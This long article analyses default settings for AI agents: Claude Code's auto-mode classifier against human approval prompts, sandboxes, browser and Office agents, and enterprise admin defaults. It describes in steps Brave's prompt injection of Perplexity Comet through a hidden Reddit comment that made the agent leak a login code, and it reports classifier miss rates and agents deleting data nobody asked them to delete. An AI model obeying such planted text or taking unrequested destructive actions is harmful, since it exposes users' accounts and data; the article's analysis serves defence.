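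Replacing the testers with the classifier cuts the number of missed commands from 910 to 116. Auto mode could also increase the number of dangerous attempts, because people give the agent more to do and watch it less. But attempts would have to rise to about 7.8 times their current number for as many to get through as under the old prompts. Anthropic says auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. If dangerous attempts rose by the same proportion, 145 would get through instead of 116.

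Approval fatigue, a common explanation for why prompts fail, doesn't account for most of the failures in the study. Testers did get worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. But they missed about 83 percent even before they had time to get tired, so showing people fewer of the same prompts wouldn't fix the problem.

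### Would real developers do better?

The testers were working in a test environment on someone else's project, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. A developer with a week of unsaved work might read the same prompt very differently.

According to Anthropic's announcement, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The announcement also reports that real users with real code approve nearly everything and write broad allow rules. But neither fact establishes how many dangerous commands real users catch. To show how much depends on that number, the table gives the increase in dangerous attempts that would cancel auto mode's advantage, first with the classifier's 11 percent miss rate from the experiment and then with the 17 percent from Anthropic's 52 real cases.

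| Share of dangerous commands the user would catch | If the classifier misses 11% | If the classifier misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (the paid testers) | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| 60% | 3.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | None; auto mode is already worse | None; auto mode is already worse |

Real developers could be four times as good as the testers and auto mode would still do better, provided the number of attempts didn't more than double. Its advantage would be small only for people who catch about four in five attempts. Such people surely exist, and they have the most reason to change the setting back.

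The 17 percent figure is probably closer to everyday use. A planted command has nothing to do with the user's task, so a classifier that compares actions with requests has a good chance of detecting it. Drastic actions by Claude are harder to classify when they are plausibly part of the task. Anthropic has changed the classifier since it measured the 17 percent, so the current rate may be lower.

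### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

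These users did have a stake in their code, so this is the best reply to the main objection to the experiment. However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, reversing the ranking. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates needed to check this. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode. If auto mode sessions are longer, each has more chances to go wrong, so a lower rate per session would understate the mode's advantage.

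In May and June auto mode was still opt-in, so its users were volunteers who had found it and may have had safer projects or better habits. Anthropic could now get a much cleaner comparison by starting a randomly chosen group of new users in Manual mode and counting serious harm per completed task in both groups.

Two outside organisations tested auto mode before August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and found weaknesses in the classifier, which Anthropic then tried to repair. The repaired classifier did clearly better on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. This is good evidence that the repairs also help against unfamiliar attacks, though these attacks were deliberately harder than normal work.

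Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of the attacks got past recent Claude models in auto mode. Almost none worked on the same models with permission checks bypassed, either. Most of the protection evidently came from the models themselves, so the result is weak evidence for auto mode's classifier. OpenAI's Codex did worse with its own automated reviewer, although OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

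Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this work, and it wanted to make the change. Publishing the 17 percent miss rate counts in its favour, but a customer deciding whether to keep the default should still look for evidence from people with nothing to gain from it.

### What independent studies found

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the least favourable result for automated review. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money or deleting something. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

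Yan's counts imply that the rule writers stopped about 40 percent of the excessive actions. The published differences between the groups imply that people who approved each action stopped about 60 percent, and the automated reviewer about 54 percent. Six points is too small a difference in a study of this size to show that people did better than the reviewer, but they certainly did not do worse by anything like the gap between 13.6 and 89.

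The study's design may explain why. The prompts described actions in everyday terms, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. By contrast, a developer may see hundreds of harmless shell commands before a dangerous one. The study also used an automated reviewer that wasn't Anthropic's. Still, the result suggests that people can supervise an agent tolerably well when the requests are few and easy to understand.

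Letting users write their own rules instead of setting a default for them had the worst results in Yan's study. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. That postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and they often approved the action then. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time once setup was included.

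Programmers' permission prompts are often much harder to judge than Yan's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let all actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. Accident reports can't establish how often each problem occurs, because approvals that go well aren't reported. But they do suggest that it would help if prompts explained what a command would do to the user's files, which Anthropic's experiment did not try.

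*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review can't catch every harmful action they approve, because an agent can read a password file or delete a database without leaving any trace in the code.

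In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and answer more prompts. Still, the pattern suggests that a warning about the risks would do little to make the old default safer. The survey recruited people through LinkedIn and a paid research platform, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

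Most developers in the survey wanted more than reliability before giving agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses included requests for limits on what agents can reach, ways to see what they do or ways to undo their mistakes. A classifier mainly improves the decision about whether to act. OpenAI has built its default around a different kind of protection, limits on what an agent can reach.

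### The sandbox default in Codex

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs on the user's computer inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The sandbox typically confines Codex to the current project and blocks network access by default. Codex asks the user before going beyond these limits.

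OpenAI also has an automated reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, introduced it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* and called it "a safer default" for coding agents, but it is not the default in the product. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, says that desktop app users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. Enabling it only adds it to the menu and doesn't change existing chats.

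| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Mode for someone who makes no choice | Auto mode | Ask for approval |
| What runs without review | File reads and most edits in the project | File reads, edits and routine commands inside the sandbox |
| Who reviews other actions | The classifier | The user |
| Automated review | On by default | Opt-in |
| Running without checks | Opt-in | Opt-in |

Codex's default still depends on a person to judge the most consequential requests, and nothing suggests that its users read prompts more carefully than Claude Code users do. Its advantage is that ordinary work doesn't require approval, and the sandbox limits what an unnoticed harmful command can reach. OpenAI also keeps approval separate from the sandbox, so turning on Auto-review changes the reviewer but does not enlarge the sandbox.

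Anthropic offers a sandbox in Claude Code but calls it high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Developers will soon turn off a default that stops half of their normal work, as the quarter of sessions with checks bypassed suggests. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent confined to a project can still wreck that project.

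Claude Code lets users combine the classifier with a sandbox. A sandbox could have contained some of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, such as those that needed the network, but Anthropic's study did not measure how many. The study compared auto mode with prompts that most testers barely examined, not with a sandbox or a few well-explained prompts for the actions that matter most. The published evidence therefore supports replacing the old prompts for most users, but does not show that a classifier alone is the best replacement.

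The case for making auto mode the default is weakest for work on live systems, where one harmful command that the classifier misses can affect thousands of people. Anthropic still recommends that developers review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to these systems. The classifier helps by blocking production releases by default, but a developer who has never opened the settings still starts this work in auto mode and may not know about the recommendation.

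## Judging defaults for agents in operating systems, browsers and office software

A developer who installs Claude Code has chosen a tool that runs commands, but most people who find an agent in Windows, Chrome or Word already had that software for other reasons and got the agent in an update. How much harm an agent can do depends largely on its host, the software it works inside.

An agent in an operating system can reach files and other programs, and one in a browser can reach any account the user is logged in to. When a user logs in, the website stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. If an agent clicks "Send" in that browser, the browser sends the cookie too, so the website usually treats the click as the user's own. An agent in an office program has less reach, but it can directly change the document, which may be a contract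 or a company's accounts.

In each host, a default can cover the feature's presence, its activity or its permission to act.

### Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, computers with a chip for running AI locally. Recall regularly saves a snapshot of the screen so the user can later search for a half-remembered web page or slide. Microsoft planned to release it as a preview on 18 June, switched on by default. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, then found that malware on the computer could read the database where Recall stored text from the screen.

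On 7 June, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during setup. Microsoft also encrypted the database and required users to confirm their identity through Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, before viewing their snapshots. Six days later, the company postponed the release and decided to test Recall first with Windows Insiders, its volunteer testers. They received it in November, according to *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024).

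Recall became more widely available on 25 April 2025 but remained opt-in. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced the "general availability" of "Recall (preview)", which combines two release stages. In July 2026, Microsoft still called Recall a preview and left it off for anyone who had not opted in.

Recall records what is on the screen only if the user opts in. However, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, every user of a Copilot+ PC sees it pinned to the taskbar, though they can remove it from Windows. Permission to act is hardly an issue, because Recall doesn't operate other programs. Once a user opts in, a filter that tries to leave out passwords and card numbers is on by default.

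Each user of a computer must opt in to Recall separately. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, workplace administrators can offer Recall to employees but cannot start saving snapshots for them. This protects the user, but Recall may still capture messages that other people send them. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its window on Windows 11 by default, mainly because of Recall.

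Microsoft is also testing Context Vault, a more limited alternative to Recall, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* from October 2026. Users have to install it from the Microsoft Store and add material by hand, so it is neither installed nor active by default. People who forget to add a page won't find it later, which is the problem Recall was meant to solve.

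### Agents in Windows 11

The "Experimental agentic features" setting, which creates a workspace for agents in Windows, was off by default when Microsoft last revised its guide in December 2025. Unlike in Recall, one administrator turns the setting on for everyone who uses the computer. On a family PC, a parent's choice also covers a teenager's account, but the teenager would still have to start an agent such as Copilot Actions before the setting had any effect.

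Agents can ask to use the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos folders, which hold most of what many people keep on a computer. The "Never allow" setting covers only those six. An agent can still open any folder shared with every account on the PC and, by default, any app installed for all users. To keep agents out of tax records stored in a shared folder, a family would have to move them or restrict access to that folder.

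Microsoft warns that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection and may also "hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs", so an agent could damage a file without an attacker. One of Microsoft's principles for these features is that users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. The "Allow Always" option fits that principle only if one click can count as approval for all later access to the folders.

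Agents can also work through connectors, which give them direct access to a program or system tool, instead of clicking through its menus. Windows comes with several connectors, including one for File Explorer, according to Microsoft. By default, connectors run in a contained environment, and Windows checks permissions and logs each interaction, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025). The log helps someone work out which agent changed a file, but only after the change.

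Windows 11's 2026 update, 26H2, made some agent features harder to avoid. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, describes an agent in the Settings app that finds a setting from a plain-language request and changes it. Microsoft created a policy that removes this agent, but only for the Enterprise, IoT Enterprise and Education editions. People with Home or Pro, the editions on most consumer PCs, cannot fully disable the agent or the connectors. Miranda adds that some of these policies are still tied to test versions, so Microsoft could extend them to other editions.

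This default makes the features available, but the Settings agent still waits for a request, and agents need explicit permission before they read or change files through File Explorer. An unwanted search box does much less harm than an unwanted file deletion. Still, people who cannot remove the connectors depend on Microsoft to keep the permission step, and would have no simple way to opt out in advance if Microsoft changed it.

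So far, Microsoft has mostly kept that step. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a company announcement from October 2026, says that Copilot will use information on the PC and take action "with your permission". Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists three kinds of features that the update turns on for organisations, none of which is an agent: settings backup, taskbar shortcuts and improvements to File Explorer.

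Microsoft also plans to offer Copilot in the taskbar's search box as an opt-in feature. TechRadar's *'Opt-in always becomes opt-out later'*, from November 2026, sums up how some users reacted. "Always" is too strong, because Recall moved from opt-out to opt-in and has stayed there. But these users have reason to be suspicious, and Apple provided a good example in 2025.

### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs that includes rewriting text and summarising notifications. Apple asked iPhone users whether they wanted it in iOS 18.1 and 18.2, the first two versions to include it. With iOS 18.3, released in January 2025, Apple turned it on automatically on compatible phones, according to release notes reported by 9to5Mac. Apple made the same change on iPads and Macs. Apple still labelled the features a beta, according to heise online's *Apple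 switches Apple Intelligence on automatically in future*.

The new default also applied to people who already had iOS 18.1 or 18.2, according to TechRadar's *iOS 18.3 is here with a major change*. Apple had already asked many of them whether they wanted the features, and some had presumably said no. If the update turned the features on for those people too, Apple overrode their choice. It could have avoided this by applying the new default only to people it had never asked.

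In the same update that turned Apple Intelligence on by default, Apple turned off notification summaries for news and entertainment apps, the part whose mistakes had been most public. In December 2024, one summary falsely attributed to the BBC a report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a US insurance executive, had shot himself. A single master switch is convenient, but the features it controls may not all be equally ready.

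This default let Apple Intelligence show summaries without a request, but gave it little permission to act, because a bad summary misleads the reader without changing the original message. Apple's change is therefore a weak precedent for turning on an agent that can send or delete things.

### Browsers

Browser makers have generally made their agents easy to find but left them idle until the user asks for something. The table shows how each agent was set up at or soon after its release, and the companies may have changed this since.

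| Browser | Release of the agent | For someone who makes no choice | Protection for sensitive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | January 2026, for US subscribers to two paid AI plans | Gemini button visible to eligible users; the agent waits for a task | Asks before purchases, social media posts and signing in with a saved password |
| Edge | Copilot Mode in July 2025, as an experiment; more agent functions in October | Copilot Mode off | Asks before using browsing history or saved logins |
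| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025, as a preview for paying users | Sidebar available; agent mode off until selected | Pauses on sites such as banks to make sure the user is watching |
| Perplexity Comet | July 2025 for top-tier subscribers; free to all in October | Assistant present and able to act when asked | Asks before actions such as purchases and sending emails |
| Brave | December 2025, in a test version | Off until the user enables an experimental option | Works in a separate profile, without the user's existing logins |

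In all five browsers, a person who never gives the assistant a task is much less exposed than someone whose chatbot has memory on. The default matters most once the person gives it a task, because the default determines how much the agent may do.

Brave's researchers demonstrated the problem in August 2025 with an attack on Comet. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted both in a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have taken over the Perplexity account. The user had asked only for a summary, but by default Comet could also click, read email and post while carrying out that request. Perplexity responded with fixes. Brave makes a competing browser and had an interest in publicising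 the flaw, but its demonstration is convincing because it lays out every step.

A browser normally stops one website from reading what another displays, so a comment on Reddit can't open someone's email. An agent that can read both tabs can carry information between them. Atlas reduces this danger by separating the sidebar from agent mode, so a user who only wants a page explained doesn't have to let the AI click. Brave's separate profile goes further, since an agent without the user's logins has no inbox to read. That agent is also less useful, because many chores people want to delegate, such as changing a booking, require a login.

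Confirmation works best for actions that are easy to recognise, such as payments. Requests to confirm them are fairly rare and easy to understand, much like the ones that Yan's participants judged tolerably well. A leak can be harder to spot, because an agent can pass on a private detail by opening a web address that contains it, and the browser may treat this as ordinary navigation. Someone judging a browser's default should therefore check which sites the agent can visit while logged in, as well as which actions trigger a prompt.

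Mozilla has been more cautious than most about making AI features active in its browser, and its AI Controls for Firefox can block all of them. Brave was also the most cautious of the five about including an agent, because users of the release version of its browser did not get one when testing began.

### Agent Mode in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

Microsoft introduced Agent Mode as a preview for Word and Excel in September 2025, with PowerPoint to follow. On 22 April 2026, it made the feature the default experience for customers with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI subscription for organisations, or Microsoft 365 Premium, a plan for individuals (Microsoft, *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*, 2026). The announcement doesn't use the old name, but Windows Report's *Copilot Agent Mode is now generally available in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*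 identifies the feature as Agent Mode.

It is less clear whether the features were on by default for the cheaper Personal and Family plans. Microsoft said only that they were "also available" to those subscribers, while Thurrott's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Add New Agentic AI Features* reported that they were on by default for consumer subscriptions in general. Microsoft's wording is the safer guide because it specifies the two groups for whom Agent Mode was the default.

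According to Aldridge's *Microsoft Copilot Just Changed How You Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, Copilot used to answer questions in a side panel and make suggestions that the user could accept or ignore. After the change, it could carry out several steps in the document itself. The new version arrived automatically and at no extra cost, and people opened the same panel to use it.

Suppose someone asks Copilot to tidy a list of 400 orders. The old Copilot might have explained how to find duplicates, and the user would have checked each one before deleting it. The new Copilot might delete 12 rows itself, including two that were real repeat orders, and the user would then have to find the mistake in a finished spreadsheet.

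This default covers permission to act. Copilot was already present and active for these subscribers, and it still responds only to requests. But a request that used to produce advice can now produce an edit. Someone who had learned from months of use that Copilot did not edit documents had no reason to word requests more carefully.

Microsoft says users can review the changes and keep the ones they want. The edits happen in an open document, so users can try the Undo command first. If the file is stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage, they can also restore an earlier version, although this can discard good work done since. Closing the file without saving may not help, because AutoSave stores changes to these files as they happen. None of these remedies can correct a copy the user has already emailed to a client.

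Microsoft's announcement describes no way to return to a Copilot that only makes suggestions. A user can write "don't change the document" in a request, but the model could misread that instruction, and the user has to remember to include it every time. Microsoft's personal subscription plans have offered an "Enable Copilot" box in each app's options, but clearing it removes the suggestions as well as the edits. A separate setting for whether Copilot may edit would preserve the choice that these users had before April.

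There was little evidence of reliability. Microsoft reported at the preview's launch that Agent Mode in Excel completed 57.2 percent of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, compared with 71.3 percent for people. In April, Microsoft said that newer models handled multi-step edits more reliably and that use and satisfaction had risen, but it gave no new error rate. Satisfaction scores can't replace error rates, because users may be pleased with a result without noticing its mistakes, such as two orders missing from a tidied list.

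Microsoft's plans for Agent Mode also show where the default was weakest. Microsoft planned more reliable editing for "complex, high-stakes work like finance spreadsheets and legal documents", and easier ways to preview changes and understand the reasons for them. For someone who edits contracts, these improvements should have come before the default change. The April default was reasonable for a birthday invitation or a first draft, where the user will read the whole result anyway.

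### Which companies moved slowest

| Feature | First release to users or testers | Default for someone who makes no choice | Time as an opt-in feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | March 2026 | On for most subscribers from August 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Apple Intelligence | July 2024 | On from January 2025 | Under 6 months |
| Agent Mode in Office | September 2025 | On for Copilot and Premium subscribers from April 2026 | Under 7 months |
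| Recall | November 2024 | Off as of July 2026 | 20 months without a change |

Microsoft has been the slowest of these companies with Recall, but it took less than seven months with Agent Mode in Office. A company's record with one product is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with another.

The difference between the two products makes some sense. Recall would collect material all day without the user asking, while Agent Mode edits a document that the user has open and has asked about. Many Agent Mode users also had a subscription that they or their employer had bought partly for its AI. Microsoft would have been much harder to defend if it had turned Recall on after seven months and left Agent Mode off.

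Microsoft originally planned to switch Recall on by default 29 days after announcing it, and changed course only after public criticism. Windows Central's *Microsoft is reevaluating its AI efforts on Windows 11*, from early 2026, describes further criticism in November 2025, when the head of Windows wrote that Windows would become an "agentic OS" and received thousands of overwhelmingly negative replies. According to the article's unnamed sources, Microsoft then began to reconsider some of its AI features in Windows.

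Public criticism of Recall worked partly because anyone can picture a computer photographing their screen. People are less likely to protest about whether an assistant suggests an edit or makes it, even though that difference matters more to someone whose spreadsheet contains an error.

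## Setting defaults for a whole organisation

Recall's critics were mostly worried about their own computers, where each user could make the final choice. At work, an administrator usually makes that choice, and if they miss a notice about a changed default, thousands of people can get a new feature.

### How a setting gets its value

Suppose an engineer at a bank wants to connect GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, to the system where the bank tracks software faults. Under GitHub's rules, whether the engineer can do so can depend on four parties. GitHub sets the default. The bank can use its top-level enterprise account to turn the feature on or off for everyone, or it can leave the decision to its organisations, smaller accounts that might each belong to one division. If the bank leaves it to them, each organisation's owner chooses for that division. The engineer chooses last,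 from the options that remain.

An enterprise's explicit choice normally determines the setting, and if the enterprise delegates the decision, the organisation's choice applies. An unconfigured policy is harder to interpret because it differs from a delegated one, and its effect depends on the supplier's rule at the time, which GitHub has changed.

In October 2026, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available. This is an auto-approval mode in which a language model approves clearly safe requests and refers the rest to the user. An enterprise administrator can disable the mode, block the riskier "Allow All" mode, or choose the mode in which new sessions start. Developers can still switch to any mode the administrator permits. If the chosen starting mode is unavailable or prohibited, the session starts with manual approval, which is the right fallback.

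"Let organizations decide" doesn't cover employees who get Copilot directly from the enterprise. A separate setting determines which features they get. Other employees have access through several organisations. If the bank's payments division disables a feature and its research division enables it, an engineer who belongs to both will usually have it, because GitHub normally applies the less restrictive policy. A division therefore can't reliably block a feature for its own staff, though the enterprise usually can.

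### How GitHub changed what a blank means

In November 2025, GitHub fixed a fault that had let some organisations turn on policies their enterprise had never configured. An unconfigured enterprise policy then counted as Disabled for the organisations below it, which GitHub said kept policies restricted unless an enterprise administrator enabled or delegated them. The change did not affect organisations that had already turned a policy on.

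In the same month, GitHub gave administrators their first policy for agent mode in code editors. Agent mode had been on for everyone until then, so GitHub set the policy to Enabled "to prevent disruption". Administrators got the control only after their developers had the feature, and they had to change the setting to restrict it.

GitHub next changed the default for new AI models. Since February 2026, individual Copilot users had been getting them without visiting the settings, according to *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026). In July, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* gave organisations 28 days' notice that new generally available models would be on by default. GitHub began applying the policy on 26 August and planned to finish by 1 September. Models that an administrator had explicitly enabled or disabled kept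 their settings.

GitHub then did the same for features. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) describes the changelog entry of 24 September and the accompanying documentation. Administrators could set a global policy to Enabled, Disabled or "Let organizations decide", and GitHub set it to Enabled for those who did not choose. From 22 October, generally available features that nobody had configured would follow this policy. Previews would stay opt-in, and an administrator's choice about a preview would carry over when the feature became generally available.

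| Date | Setting that nobody had configured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Enterprise policies in general | Off for the organisations below |
| November 2025 | New policy for agent mode in code editors | On |
| From 26 August 2026 | Most generally available models | Follow a global policy, on unless changed |
| From 22 October 2026 | Eligible generally available features | Follow a second global policy, on unless changed |
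| From 22 October 2026 | Preview features | Still off |

The change reached accounts gradually. On 22 October, GitHub's changelog listed the global default for features as generally available, but Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot’s defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026) found that the documentation still called the policy inactive that day. Administrators had to check their company's own account to see whether a feature was on.

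GitHub's promise to keep explicit choices is a good one, but it doesn't protect administrators who relied on the earlier default. Someone who read the November 2025 rule could reasonably have left a policy blank because blank meant off. Eleven months later, GitHub treated the same blank as permission, so an administrator who wanted to keep the feature off had to disable it explicitly, which the earlier rule had not required.

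GitHub has recognised the problem with inferring a choice. When it began enforcing the model policy, it said in *Global model policy generally available* that it was considering removing the "Delegate to default policy" state, so that every policy would reflect an intentional choice. That would be close to active choice. Yet less than a month later, GitHub announced a feature policy that again relied on settings left blank.

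The exclusions show that GitHub was more cautious about where data is stored than about what an agent can reach. According to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*, models outside its data retention agreement stay off regardless of the global policy, as do open-weight models, which anyone can download. The feature policy also leaves out a setting for storing local sessions in the cloud, according to Digital Matters. But it does cover MCP servers, which connect Copilot to outside tools and data, although someone still has to connect a server before Copilot can use it.

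### Chat and the agent under one policy

On 28 August, GitHub (2026) announced a plan to merge Copilot Chat on github.com, Copilot Chat in its mobile app, and the cloud agent, which carries out programming tasks on remote computers. A single policy would replace the separate ones. The merged service would launch no earlier than 28 September and would then be on by default.

If an administrator opted out, the company would lose Copilot on github.com and in the mobile app. Under the separate policies, a company could let employees ask questions there while keeping the agent off, but the planned policy would require it to allow both or neither. Copilot's desktop app and command-line version have their own policies, so the company could still use those, but they're less convenient for someone who mostly asks questions in a browser.

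The merger would also extend the retention of chat data from 28 days to the life of the account. In an account that lasts five years, the earliest chats would be kept about 65 times as long. A company that promises its clients to delete such records after a month would have to change that promise or stop using the service, even if it had no objection to the agent.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot-Umbau*, points out that GitHub announced the longer retention in a notice headed "policies and billing". GitHub labelled the setting that administrators had to review "Copilot cloud agent (coming soon)". Someone in charge of chat or data protection could easily have skipped both.

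There are practical reasons for the merger. Cornelißen acknowledges that one policy is easier to manage than three, and GitHub expected the new sandbox to make the agent faster. But GitHub could offer a single service and still let administrators turn off the agent's ability to carry out tasks. Without that option, a low opt-out rate would be weak evidence that companies want the agent, since many might accept it to keep chat.

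### Microsoft's tenant defaults

Microsoft announces changes to its business software in an online message centre for administrators. In November 2025, it announced there that Copilot Chat in Outlook would draw on the entire inbox, calendar and meetings of employees without a full Copilot licence, instead of a single email thread (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft tagged this as a major change but told administrators "No admin action is required", a phrase it also used for Agent Mode in Word and Excel.

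Nothing was required for the feature to arrive. But administrators skim these notices for work they have to do, and some would take the phrase to mean that they had nothing to decide, even though the notice went on to describe how they could manage the feature.

In another case, one default depended on an earlier one. In February 2026, Microsoft began releasing agents that draft documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft (2025) said the agents would be on by default in tenants that had enabled models from Anthropic. But according to Microsoft, a new switch for those models was already on for most commercial customers when it appeared on 8 December 2025, and it took effect on 7 January. An administrator who missed both notices could therefore end up with the agents without having chosen to enable the models.

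Microsoft had a reason for turning the models on. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) explains that Anthropic had become a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data for Microsoft, so Microsoft's own data protection terms now applied. That removed one objection to the models, but a tenant might still not want the agents that came with them.

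Tenants in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries started with the general switch off. Microsoft then added a separate setting for its Office apps. According to the notice quoted in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, this setting was on by default in those regions if the general switch was off, and Anthropic's models would become available in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May 2026. Administrators relying on the general switch had to find the second setting too. Runbook Lab's *Claude in Copilot on by default 9 December* reports that Microsoft is due to turn on Claude models in Copilot for EU and EFTA tenants on 9 December 2026 unless they opt out.

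Even an explicit "off" setting can leave some features on. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) announced that these two agents would stay available to licensed users even if an administrator disabled agents in the main settings. Microsoft cited customer feedback and described the two as part of the core product. Administrators could still block them individually in a separate inventory. Microsoft also says in a support article that only its Support staff can turn off generally available Copilot features in Power Platform, its tools for building business apps. Customers can turn off previews themselves, but they lose that control when a feature becomes generally available.

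Anthropic has promised to email Enterprise administrators before it changes the default in its other Claude apps. An email is harder to overlook than an entry in a long list, and administrators don't have to visit the right page to see it. But it is still only notice, and GitHub's method was better in one respect. Before 22 October, GitHub displayed a banner with the number of policies the administrator had not configured, which turned a general announcement into a specific list of things to check.

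### A procedure for administrators

The first job is to list every setting that nobody has configured, including those for models and outside connections. Labels can make these settings hard to spot. "Delegate to default policy" looks like a decision, but its effect changes whenever the global policy does. GitHub's automatic code review has an effort level called "Default", which used to mean Lite. In its August notice, GitHub said that "Default" would mean Balanced from 28 September, and that only customers who had explicitly selected Lite would keep it. The list will also miss features that have no setting, such as those in Power Platform.

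Next, someone has to decide the global policy. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a consultancy's guide, recommends Disabled for companies with no process for reviewing new AI features. This is sensible, because companies often take longer to decide than the notice period allows. If notices arrive at random times, a committee that meets every 30 days has a 93 percent chance of meeting within GitHub's 28-day notice period, and a 47 percent chance of meeting within the two weeks that OpenAI gave for Dots. For a committee that meets every 91 days, the chances are 31 and 15 percent.

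Turning models off by default can cause problems when the supplier retires an old one. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* lists ten models that GitHub is withdrawing between 16 November and 18 December 2026. The replacements generally turn on automatically, unless the administrator has switched off the global default. In that case, developers could lose a model they rely on and have no replacement until someone enables it.

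GitHub will retire Claude Fable 5 on 14 December and suggests Claude Fable 5.2 as its replacement. But Fable 5.2 requires data retention, so GitHub (2026) keeps it off until an administrator turns it on. Even a company that accepts every other default has to decide before 14 December whether to turn it on.

Administrators still have to make this decision themselves when a supplier recommends settings. Microsoft (2026) recommends ten settings because they improve "adoption, satisfaction, and retention", and one of them gives employees access to Microsoft's own agents. The list is useful for getting more out of Copilot, but an administrator needs to assess the risks separately.

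High-risk items need an explicit setting whatever the global policy is. For Copilot, these include MCP servers and any mode that approves every action. The enterprise should set them itself, since one organisation's permissive setting can override another's strict one. It should also check what each control covers. For example, GitHub's MCP policy doesn't control access to GitHub's own MCP server from other companies' programs, such as Cursor or Claude.

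Explicit settings can also expire. Asböck (2026), in *Microsoft plans to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites*, reports that some administrators had excluded particular sites from Copilot during its preview in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. Microsoft planned to stop honouring those exclusions after 1 November 2026, a month after general availability, so administrators had to protect the sites again with different tools. When Asböck wrote in September, Microsoft had announced this only in its documentation.

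A setting can change meaning while keeping its name. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) redefined "Enabled" for GitHub Models, a separate service. The setting had let an enterprise's organisations choose whether to turn the service on, but after the change it forced the service on for all of them. An enterprise that wanted to leave them the choice had to select "No policy" instead. Administrators should therefore recheck important settings whenever a feature leaves preview or the supplier rewrites its options.

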